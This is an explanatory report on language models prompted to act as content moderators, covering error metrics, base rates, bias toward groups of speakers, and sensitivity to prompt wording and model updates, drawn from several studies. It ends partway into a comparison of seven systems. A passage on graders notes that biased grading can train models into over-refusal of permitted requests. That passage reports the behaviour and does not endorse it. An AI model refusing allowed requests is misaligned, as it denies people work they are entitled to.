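# Biases and instabilities of prompted language models as content moderators

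## Prompted moderators and how their errors are measured

Content moderation means checking what people post on a platform against the platform's rules, and removing or restricting what breaks them. Volunteers and paid reviewers do some of this work, and software does some. The software at first used lists of forbidden words, and later used classifiers that developers train on labelled examples. More recently, platforms and researchers have begun to use general language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A prompted moderator is a general language model that receives a written policy and a text in its prompt and judges whether the text breaks the policy. The method is cheap to set up and easy to change, but its mistakes can fall more heavily on some groups of speakers than on others, and its verdicts can change when nothing relevant to the policy has changed.

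### From policy to verdict

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) includes a complete example of a moderation prompt. The researchers set up OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as a moderator for 95 communities on the discussion site Reddit. The prompt named and described the community and listed its rules by number, followed by a comment and instructions to return a yes or no on removal, the text and numbers of any rules broken, a rating from 1 to 5 of how serious the violation was, and an explanation. To moderate a different community, the researchers changed the list of rules.

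Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named the approach in *Policy-as-Prompt* and compared it with the older pipeline, in which policy writers produce guidelines, annotators label examples by those guidelines, and a classifier is trained to reproduce the labels. The classifier is never given the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out; it learns whatever boundary best separates the texts labelled unsafe from the rest. A new policy therefore means retraining, usually on new labels, whereas with a prompted moderator it means editing the prompt. The drawback is that the prompt's wording has to convey the whole policy, while a large labelled dataset, as Palla and colleagues note, smooths over individual slips and ambiguities.

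A moderation endpoint is a trained model that a company offers as a service. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, lists 13 fixed categories of harm for its endpoint, including harassment, hate and self-harm. The endpoint returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Developers cannot give it their own policy and can only decide how to use the scores. OpenAI warns that rules built on these scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

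Some systems fall between these types. The gpt-oss-safeguard models accept any written policy in the prompt, but OpenAI fine-tuned them for this kind of classification and published ready-made policies for them in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning over a policy takes time and computing power. In some areas it runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to a reasoning model. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take a policy in ordinary language but return only a choice, a probability or a score.

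*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, gives a formula for how a general language model produces a score. The prompt q combines an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and the model assigns a probability to each permitted label given q. The score is the probability of the label "violation". Kumar and colleagues instead asked the model to write a rating from 1 to 5 as part of its answer.

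The policy is also seldom the only instruction the model receives. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of prompts in which the model developer's instructions outrank those of businesses and users. On this account, a platform that seems to be writing hard rules is adding one instruction to the hierarchy, and other instructions may conflict with it.

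### Counting errors

Suppose that every text has a correct verdict. A moderator's flags then divide into true positives (TP), which do break the policy, and false positives (FP), which do not. The texts it leaves alone divide into false negatives (FN), which are violations it missed, and true negatives (TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall, the share of violating texts that the moderator flags: TP / (TP + FN).
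- False positive rate, the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision, the share of flagged texts that do break the policy: TP / (TP + FP).
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Papers often report only F1, which is calculated without true negatives. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) held true positives, false positives and false negatives fixed and raised true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.900, even though the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged fell from 100% to about 0.1%.

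When a moderator returns a score, its operator has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. In another of their constructed scenarios, with 2,000 test cases of which a tenth were positive, Baygin and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.28. Recall rose from 82% to 95%, but the false positive rate rose from 6% to about 19% and precision fell from 60% to 35%. Which setting is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a threat than to wrongly remove a joke. A moderator that returns only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so its operator has to change the prompt to shift the balance between these two errors.

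Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on the moderator. On a hypothetical site with 10,000 comments a day, 200 comments, or 2%, break the rules. A moderator with a recall of 80% flags 160 of the 200. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable comments, so only 160 of its 650 flags are correct, a precision of 25%. If the false positive rate doubles to 10%, the wrong flags rise to 980 and precision drops to 14%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when precision is low. At the 5% false positive rate, the moderator's accuracy is 94.7%, which is lower than the 98% achieved by a program that never flags anything.

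Precision equals πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of texts that violate, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. The table applies this formula to 10,000 comments at a recall of 80%.

| Share violating | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 6.25% | 5% | 500 | 469 | 52% |
| 4.28% | 5% | 342 | 479 | 42% |
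| 2% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 2% | 10% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 1% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The second and third rows use real base rates. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated that 6.25% of comments in Reddit's 97 most popular communities broke widely accepted platform norms in 2016, and 4.28% in 2020–2021. The 2% rate is lower than both estimates, but even at the 2016 rate, nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

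The first row matters when reading the research because many test sets are half violations. Kumar and colleagues drew 500 removed and 500 unremoved comments from each community. For r/movies, a film forum, they reported a precision of 95% and a recall of 68%, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 3.6%. If only 2% of comments were violations, the same moderator would have a precision of about 28%.

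Companies can also choose which denominator to use. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the same mistaken removals at about one in ten of all removals and fewer than one in 1,000 of everything posted. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave an enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures cover Meta's enforcement as a whole, not a prompted moderator. For comparison, the moderator on the invented site would need a false positive rate of about 0.2% to reach a precision of 90%.

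### Bias and instability

The errors behind an overall false positive rate may be very unevenly spread. Suppose that one group of users writes 980 of the 9,800 acceptable comments on the invented site. If the moderator wrongly flags 14% of theirs and 4% of everyone else's, the overall rate is still 5%, but the group gets 137 of the 490 wrong flags, nearly three times its share. Bias here means that errors tend in one direction for a group of speakers or a feature of the text. Instability means that a verdict changes without a relevant cause, for instance when someone changes the policy's punctuation or runs the same prompt again.

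A moderator can be biased or unstable without being both. Reddit's AutoModerator, a rule-based bot that matches keywords, is perfectly stable, so it repeats the same mistakes every time. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter against transgender topics matched the letters "tren". A moderator that flagged one comment in twenty at random would treat all groups alike but be useless, because its verdicts would depend on chance. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can steady an unstable verdict, but it does not correct an error that recurs in every run.

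Instability may not show up in accuracy figures at all. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort 2,115 playlist requests from a music platform into "not violating" or a category of harm. Two versions of the policy that differed only in punctuation and concision reached average accuracies of 0.7890 and 0.7897 but produced different predictions for some requests. Two prompts that are each wrong on 21% of texts could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 42% of them. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes this sensitivity to wording as an obstacle to consistent enforcement, because a platform that rewords a policy may also change decisions on content that the revision was not meant to affect.

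The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when something irrelevant to the policy changes. Measuring it doesn't require correct answers, because it compares the moderator's verdicts with each other. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to 3,000 sentences, either by naming it ("The Indian person said...") or by rewriting the sentence in a dialect. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of the four models tested, classified 99% of the original sentences correctly. Naming the ethnicity flipped about 2% of its verdicts, and using a dialect flipped between 8% and 11%. The researchers used a small model, Llama-3-8B, for the rewriting, and it failed outright in about 2.5% of cases, so some of the dialect flips may come from the rewriting itself.

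A flip rate does not show whether verdicts changed to hateful or to harmless. With GPT-4-turbo, the British rewrites flipped more verdicts than the African American ones. But among sentences that the models had first judged harmless, Malik and colleagues found that those with African American or Jamaican markers were the most likely to become "hateful". Many other flips went from hateful to harmless. Detecting bias therefore requires counting flips in each direction separately for each group.

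The same measures apply when the text being judged comes from another model. A grader is a model whose verdict on another model's output serves as a score in training or evaluation. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, use a prompted model as a grader. A reward model also gives outputs a numerical score, but developers first train it on preference data, typically people's choices between two answers. Further training then pushes the model being scored towards outputs that score higher. A moderator's false positive removes one acceptable comment, but a grader's false positives, if consistently biased in one direction, can train a model to avoid a whole kind of acceptable answer. One possible result is over-refusal, in which the model declines requests that the policy allows.

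### Human labels as a standard

All these measures except the flip rate require a correct verdict, which in practice is usually a human label. People often disagree about these labels. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three saw some harm but were split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

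Annotators also highlighted the words behind their choice, and in 73% of the pairs who split between those two labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. This suggests different thresholds for applying the labels more than a careless misreading by one annotator, although with only three annotators per post, Muhumuza and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations. The usual practice is to keep the majority label and discard the disagreement. Their standard classifier, trained on majority labels, had an overall accuracy of 69%, but scored about 80% on the unanimous posts and 58% on the rest.

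Experienced moderators disagree as well. Alipour and colleagues analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, and found that moderators had contradicted one another in about one case in seven. In nearly half of these cases, at least one of the moderators was a bot. The researchers then asked six language models to approve or remove comments from a balanced sample, and treated the last action in the log as the right answer. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 across the two verdicts of 0.61 where human moderators had agreed and about 0.51, close to guessing, where they had disagreed. The lower score is hard to interpret, because a mismatch is weak evidence that the model was wrong when the last moderator to act could easily have decided otherwise.

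Labels taken from moderation logs are also unreliable because a comment may have stayed up only because no moderator looked at it. Park and colleagues estimated that Reddit's moderators removed only one violating comment in twenty in 2016. Kumar and colleagues treated unremoved comments from 2016 and 2017 as acceptable. If about 6% of those comments broke platform norms, each sample of 500 contained about 30 violations, and flagging any of them counted as a false positive. On r/movies there were only about 18 false positives in total, so the error in the labels may be as large as the error rate they are used to measure.

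The standard against which errors are measured can also change. Meta reported a rise in several kinds of violating content in the third quarter of 2025 and attributed it largely to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected the labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company has begun to use AI to help measure how common violations are. If the measuring system and the moderating system make the same errors, comparing their results will not reveal them.

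Older labels also have a racial bias, which classifiers trained on them can inherit. Some texts have no single right label because the verdict depends on who is speaking. A slur from a stranger can be abuse, but when a member of the group it targets uses it without contempt, it is a reclaimed slur that a sensible hate-speech policy would allow. An annotator who sees only the sentence has to guess which it is. This also complicates the flip rate. Malik and colleagues treated the speaker's ethnicity as irrelevant, which is reasonable for most posts. But the right verdict on a reclaimed slur can depend on the speaker's identity, and in those cases a moderator would be wrong not to change its verdict on learning who the speaker is.

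## GPT-3.5 as a Reddit moderator: prompt wording and model updates

In 2023 Kumar and colleagues tested how closely OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could reproduce the decisions of Reddit's volunteer moderators. Although newer models have replaced GPT-3.5, the study is still useful because the researchers ran several prompts and two versions of the model on the same comments, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a prompt's wording from that of a model update.

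### Ninety-five sets of rules

Across the 95 communities, GPT-3.5 had a median accuracy of 64%, precision of 83% and recall of 40% on the sample of 500 removed and 500 unremoved comments. Moderators had removed most of the comments it flagged, but it missed more than half of the comments they had removed. Misses made up 87% of its errors across all communities.

Accuracy varied widely between communities. It was 82% on r/movies, but 42% on r/AskHistorians and 38% on r/askscience, which Kumar and colleagues describe as worse than a coin toss. The last two communities are built around discussion with experts, and their moderators often rely on background knowledge that the prompt did not supply. The model caught only 11% of the removed comments on r/askscience.

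The 38% accuracy reported for r/askscience doesn't fit the model's recall and precision if the sample was evenly split. With 500 removed and 500 non-removed comments, a recall of 11% and a precision of 87% mean about 55 correct flags and 8 wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 55%. Any moderator whose flags are mostly right must score above 50% on such a sample. An accuracy of 38% would fit if about two-thirds of the comments had been removed, but then a coin toss would be the wrong comparison. Recall doesn't depend on the balance of the sample, so it is better evidence that the model did badly there.

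In a few communities, false positives outnumbered false negatives. On r/NSFW_GIF, a forum for adult images, they made up 68% of the errors, often because GPT-3.5 flagged sexual content that the community exists to share. Written rules seem to leave out much of what moderators enforce. Crossmod, an earlier tool that learned from past removals in the same dataset, was 86% accurate, compared with 64% for GPT-3.5 working from the rules.

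In late 2023 the researchers repeated the test on new comments from 62 of the communities, checking after 24 hours which comments moderators had removed. The average removal rate was 2%. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% because most comments were now acceptable, but recall fell from 43% to 29% and precision from 83% to 6.2%. The base-rate formula predicts a steep fall in precision, but 6.2% is probably an underestimate. Two raters reviewed the model's errors on the news forum r/worldnews and agreed with the model on 48% of the supposed false positives. If the same share held in the live data, precision would be about 51%.

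### Reasoning steps, site rules and a missing definition

Kumar and colleagues tested two changes to the moderation prompt on r/movies, r/IAmA and r/askscience, the communities with their best, median and worst results. The first added the comment rules from the Reddiquette, Reddit's site-wide list of norms. The second ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step", a common way to make a model reason before it answers. Neither changed accuracy by more than about two percentage points, and they concluded that their results were robust to the choice of prompt.

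Accuracy does not capture all of the change. On r/movies, the Reddiquette raised recall from 68% to 72% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The model caught about 20 more of the 500 removed comments and wrongly flagged about 31 comments instead of about 18. On a site where 2% of comments break the rules, the same change would lower precision from 28% to about 19%. A difference of about a dozen wrong flags in one community is weak evidence of a general effect, but it shows that "robust" here refers to accuracy on a balanced sample.

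The paper reports the same twelve figures across the three communities, to the second decimal, for GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning and for Google's Gemini Pro with the ordinary prompt. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, in which case one of the two models' results is missing.

A separate experiment gives better support for the finding about reasoning. Kumar and colleagues had models rate the toxicity of comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan from 1 to 10, then used a cut-off to classify each comment as toxic or non-toxic. They also tried Llama 2, but only about a third of its responses contained a usable rating. The basic prompt included a definition from Google's Jigsaw unit, which roughly describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 with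 step-by-step reasoning and with the definition removed, on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Toxic comments caught | Toxic comments missed | Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With definition | 0.69 | 0.84 | 420 | 80 | 189 |
| With definition and step-by-step reasoning | 0.69 | 0.81 | 405 | 95 | 182 |
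| Without definition | 0.85 | 0.13 | 65 | 435 | 11 |

Reasoning made little difference. Without the definition, the model flagged about 76 comments, down from about 609. Precision rose because the few comments it still flagged were easy cases.

Keeping the definition and raising the cut-off would have been a better way to get fewer, more reliable flags than removing the definition. On the full set of 10,000 comments, GPT-3.5 with the definition and a cut-off of 9 had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.34. Its precision was slightly higher than without the definition, and it found more than twice as many of the toxic comments. So removing the definition seems to have made the model worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, as well as less likely to flag comments.

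However, removing a definition takes the policy out of the prompt and leaves the model with whatever "toxic" meant in its training. A moderator should change some verdicts when its policy is removed. The experiment is good evidence that definitions matter, but it doesn't show how rephrasing a definition without changing its meaning would affect verdicts.

Kumar and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on the phrasing of rules. GPT-3.5 cited 87% of restrictive rules at least once, compared with 77% of rules that prescribe behaviour and 71% of rules about format. The researchers suggest that policy writers may do better to frame rules as restrictions. But they didn't rewrite any rule to test this, and the difference may arise because users break restrictive rules more often.

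### The same prompts after an update

OpenAI released one version of GPT-3.5 on March 1, 2023 and another on June 13. With the same prompts and comments, the median scores across the 95 communities changed considerably between the two versions.

| Median score | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% |
| Precision | 75% | 83% |
| Recall | 63% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

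This shift is much larger than either added instruction produced. Small variation between identical runs is a separate problem and is unlikely to cause a 23-point change in median recall across 95 communities.

The update lowered F1, but it also made the model flag fewer acceptable comments. A hypothetical community might receive 10,000 comments a day, of which 200 break the rules. If each version had exactly its median precision and recall from the balanced test, the March version would flag 126 of the 200 and about 2,060 acceptable comments, while the June version would flag 80 of the 200 and about 800 acceptable comments. A small team that checks every flag by hand might well prefer the June version, since it would have 60% fewer comments to review. A community that relied on the model to catch abuse would miss more than a third of the violations it had been catching, even though its rules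 hadn't changed.

Kumar and colleagues could not tell why the model had shifted in this direction. They compared only two versions of one model, so the size of the change may not be typical. Still, a prompt that passed a platform's tests in May could have behaved quite differently in late June, and the platform would have discovered the change only by rerunning the prompt on a fixed set of labelled comments.

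### Adding the rest of the conversation

Many of GPT-3.5's errors seemed to come from missing context. On r/worldnews, for example, the model flagged as hate speech a comment that mocked another user's antisemitic stereotype. Kumar and colleagues therefore reran 4,131 replies that the model had misclassified, this time with the parent comment in the prompt. This corrected 35% of the errors, including 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives.

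The figure overstates the benefit of context because the researchers reran only the errors. Any change to a wrong yes-or-no verdict makes it right, so a prompt that flipped verdicts at random would also correct some errors. Whether context helps overall depends on how many correct verdicts it spoils as well. Suppose a moderator gets 9,000 of 10,000 comments right. If a new prompt fixes 350 of the 1,000 errors but reverses 4% of the correct verdicts, it creates 360 new errors and makes the moderator slightly less accurate. The lopsided result also fits a simpler explanation, that the longer prompt made GPT-3.5 more lenient in general.

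A newer experiment avoids this problem by scoring every verdict at each level of context. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) paired Reddit comments from the same discussion. In each pair, a moderator had publicly replied to one comment to say it broke a rule, and no moderator had replied to the other. The model had to pick the broken rule from the community's list or answer that no rule was broken. The test set had 2,834 pairs from 1,989 communities, and a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%.

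OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, scored 55.0% when given only the comment, the rules and a description of the community. Adding the preceding discussion, the original post, labels for the participants and any images raised the score only to 57.6%. More reasoning also made little difference, as the scores at low effort were 54.1% and 57.4%. Among the smaller open Qwen models in the test, the versions that reason before answering did worse than those that don't.

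These scores aren't comparable with GPT-3.5's accuracy in the older study, because naming the rule is harder than answering yes or no. In one example, a user wrote "You must work for Dell" and also insulted someone. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, but the moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills, so the answer counted as wrong even though the comment deserved a flag. GPT-5.2 did better on civility (69%) than on rules about relevance (44%) or low-effort posts (43%), which depend more on what a particular community expects.

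Wrong flags remained common. According to figures that Mazzoni and Failla reproduce, GPT-5.2 at high effort and without the discussion recognised 69% of the compliant comments and flagged the other 31% as breaking some rule. As in the older Reddit data, some of these comments may be violations that moderators had missed, because a comment counted as compliant if no moderator had replied to it, and Kachwala and colleagues chose the comment with the fewest votes when several were equally suitable.

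### When only the presentation changes

None of these experiments isolates a change that should make no difference. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) does so outside moderation, varying only the formatting of prompts that included a few worked examples. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions.

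The known effects are usually smaller for moderation prompts. In Palla and colleagues' experiment on playlist requests with GPT-4o-mini, a policy set out in bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version of the same policy gave the lowest. Putting the policy in a file format such as JSON or XML also changed the results. Length alone did not lower accuracy. When the researchers added facts and examples, as a platform might over several years, average accuracy improved, although some categories of harm gained less than others.

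In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested two changes to the prompt without changing the policy. The model had to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it, and Hu either reworded the instruction or swapped the two letters. Hu tested four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on three sets of roughly 200 texts each, half harmful and half harmless. XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Ethics describes everyday actions that are right or wrong, and WildGuard includes prompts written to get around safety rules. The table shows selected results. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless texts flagged, and the second is the share of harmful texts missed.

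| Model and test set | Original prompt | Reworded instruction | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 45% / 24% | 36% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 13% / 30% | 6% / 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |

On Ethics, OLMo answered (B) for 97% of the harmless texts and 80% of the harmful ones under the original prompt, so it seemed far too permissive. When the options were swapped so that (B) meant "flag", OLMo chose it for 73% of the harmless texts and 98% of the harmful ones, so it seemed far too strict. OLMo favoured (B) both times, while Gemma leaned towards (A). The experiment can't show whether the bias is towards the letter or its place in the list, but neither has anything to do with the policy.

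Hu reports that rewording kept the direction of error in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set, meaning that a model that mostly over-flagged still did so. This standard is lenient, since Llama on XSTest counts as unchanged even though rewording halved its wrong flags. Averaged over the three test sets, Llama flagged 88% of harmless texts with the original prompt, 62% with the reworded one and 37% after the letters were swapped. Repeating the original test with different random seeds hardly changed the error rates, so random variation does not explain these differences. Llama came last in the study's main ranking because it flagged 85% of harmless content, but much of that figure may be due to one particular arrangement of letters.

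In response, Hu keeps the prompt fixed when comparing two models. This makes the comparison repeatable but not necessarily fair, since Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format works for one model is only weakly related to how well it works for another. They recommend reporting a model's performance over a range of plausible formats, and the Llama results are a good reason to do so for moderators.

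Qwen2.5-7B changed less, by three or four points at most, when Hu reworded the instruction. All four models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how much the largest models would change.

Label names can also matter. Mazzoni and Failla asked Jev and Laya, the two models that return a choice or a score instead of free text, to judge sentences under Facebook's hate-speech policy. They also gave the models five similar past cases, labeled with either readable category names or arbitrary identifiers. Jev was right about whether a sentence broke the policy 83% of the time with arbitrary identifiers and 78% with readable names, even though readable names hint at what each category covers. Laya did 2.5 points better with readable names.

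Information about the speaker or the audience is harder to classify as irrelevant. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, an open Google model, whether posts were hateful, adding different cues to the prompt. Annotators in the United States, Australia, Britain, South Africa and Singapore had labelled the same English posts. Telling FlanT5-XXL which country a statement was made in brought its verdicts closer to those of annotators from each of the five countries. With the same cue, GPT-3.5 agreed more with the American, British and Australian annotators than with those from South Africa and Singapore.

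Asking a model to judge as a person of a given ethnicity or other background also changed its labels, and the effect depended on how the prompt phrased the role. No combination of role and model was sensitive to the concerns of every group, so Masud and colleagues warn against using such roles in place of human annotators. Telling the model that a certain percentage of people had labelled the post hateful influenced its verdict too. This may be useful if the percentage reflects honest user reports, but a platform that puts such figures in its prompt also lets organised groups get posts removed by reporting them in bulk.

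### Definitions, checklists and past decisions

One possible remedy is to state the policy more fully, so that the model has less to fill in. In *Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations in Hate Speech*, an undergraduate thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bunovska (2026) tested six definitions of hate speech: two from Bulgarian and Croatian law, two from the policies of Meta and Reddit, and two from an academic framework. Because the definitions disagree, Bunovska worked out the correct label for each of 3,634 short test sentences separately under each definition. The Bulgarian law, for instance, does not list gender or sexual orientation as protected characteristics, so an attack on women is not hate speech under that definition.

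Adding a definition to the prompt changed between 5% and 10% of the verdicts of two small models, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B. Most changes corrected a wrong verdict, but when Qwen received Meta's long policy, 62% of the changes made a right verdict wrong. F1 never rose by as much as 0.05. The false positive rate usually fell by more. For example, with Reddit's policy in the prompt, Flan-T5 wrongly flagged 39% of acceptable sentences instead of 54%.

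This seems to contradict the toxicity experiment, in which adding a definition to the prompt produced many more false positives. Without a definition, GPT-3.5 flagged about 2% of the non-toxic comments, whereas the two small models flagged between 43% and 82% of the acceptable sentences, depending on whose definition determined what was acceptable. The test sets differ too much to compare these rates directly, but they suggest that a definition shifts a model away from its default standard for the offence, which can increase or decrease the number of flags.

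A definition in the prompt can also have only a weak effect. Given the Bulgarian definition, Flan-T5 still flagged 54% of the sentences that were acceptable under it, and Qwen flagged 77%. A platform using a model like these would be enforcing the model's standard for hate speech at least as much as the platform's own. Both models had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first, so larger models that reason about a policy may follow it more closely.

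*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) splits the definition of hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions. A language model answers them about a text but is never asked whether the text is hate speech. The first two questions are whether the text targets a person or group because of a protected characteristic and whether it expresses hostility or contempt towards them. Others cover matters such as dehumanisation, threats and calls for exclusion. A decision tree, a short series of if-then branches learned from labelled examples, then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

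On the r/worldnews comment that mocked an antisemitic stereotype, a model could identify the text as being about Jewish people and still answer no to the question about hostility. If the model got the hostility answer wrong, a reviewer could see that this answer had caused the removal. A platform with a narrower policy could also change the tree without rewriting the questions.

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with models fine-tuned on labelled data. The fine-tuned models did better on new texts from their training dataset, although the gap narrowed with larger models. The checklist generalized better to other datasets, where the labels followed different definitions, which is useful for a platform whose policy doesn't match any public dataset. However, the model has to answer ten questions about every text, and the tree needs labelled examples, which a prompted moderator was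 supposed to make unnecessary. The checklist also remains sensitive to wording, because each question is a prompt, and rephrasing it could change an answer the tree depends on.

Past decisions can also show a model how moderators apply a rule. Mazzoni and Failla added the five most similar earlier cases to the prompt without changing the list of rules. In six large Reddit communities, the share of comments for which Jev named the correct rule or correctly found no violation rose from 53% to 65%. Under Facebook's policy, it rose from 29% to 52%. Laya gained less under Facebook's policy and got slightly worse in the six communities, so the benefit depends on the model. It also depends on the cases, because Reddit's moderators often contradict one another and a model that follows their past decisions will also repeat their inconsistencies.

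The method in *Case as Judge* doesn't use a prompt to make the final decision. Software searches a library of labelled cases for those that resemble the new text. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its current label, and no language model classifies the text afterwards. To change the policy, moderators relabel the cases. Rewording a rule therefore can't alter a verdict by accident, but someone has to work out which old cases a new rule affects, and the verdicts depend on how the software measures similarity.

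For platforms that keep the policy in the prompt, Palla and colleagues recommend testing several phrasings before deployment and recording every edit and the reason for it in a "prompt genealogy". This record would let a platform trace a sudden change in removals to a particular edit, if it also recorded which model version was running at the time.

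## Seven moderation systems and 125 groups: identity terms and slurs

In 2017 researchers at Jigsaw, the Google unit whose definition of toxicity Kumar and colleagues later put in their prompts, found that their own toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues) traced the mistake to the training data, about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

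In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share holds for the training data, the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. For "atheist", which was about as common in toxic comments as in the rest, the same calculation gives 9%. A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would therefore have been right more often than wrong on this data, but it would also have flagged every harmless comment that used the word.

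Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the terms that were most over-represented in toxic comments. They tested the model on 77,000 template sentences, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". The probability that a toxic template sentence scored higher than a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. A platform with a prompted moderator can't easily do the same, because it doesn't control the model's training data.

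### Paired sentences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of check into a standard test called HateCheck. It contains 3,728 short English sentences in 29 categories, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. The harmless sentences closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants", so a classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" must get one of them wrong. Most sentences come from templates that the researchers filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped the few with disputed labels, along with others from the same templates.

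They first tested two classifiers built on BERT, an older type of language model, and two commercial services, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, ran the same sentences through GPT-3.5, with a definition of hate speech in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly. The BERT column is for the classifier trained on the older of two Twitter datasets, and the last figure for GPT-3.5 is calculated from its results on the individual tests.

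| Type of sentence | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, names a group | 21% | 84% | 100% | 95% |
| Positive, names a group | 22% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 13% | 4% | 96% | 91% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 27% | 16% | 80% | 41% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29% | 18% | 79% | 60% |
| All hateful sentences | 76% | 90% | 9% | 99.7% |

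SiftNinja's perfect scores in the first two rows mean little, because it flagged almost nothing and missed 91% of the hateful sentences. GPT-3.5 caught nearly all the hateful sentences and rarely flagged the neutral or positive ones. Its accuracy on each test and the number of sentences per test imply that it wrongly flagged about 249 of the 1,165 harmless sentences. Only about 6 of these were neutral or positive statements naming a group, while about 159 were counter-speech, in which someone objects to hate by quoting or describing it.

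By 2023, GPT-3.5 had largely lost the original form of identity-term bias in English, but not in every language. In Hindi, it was right on 51% of the neutral sentences and 61% of the positive ones, and Das and colleagues found that it classified less than a tenth of the counter-speech correctly.

### One set of phrases, 125 groups

HateCheck covers seven groups and requires a yes-or-no label. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) covers 125 groups and compares the scores that seven systems gave the same sentences. Four of the systems were prompted models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other three were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints and Perspective.

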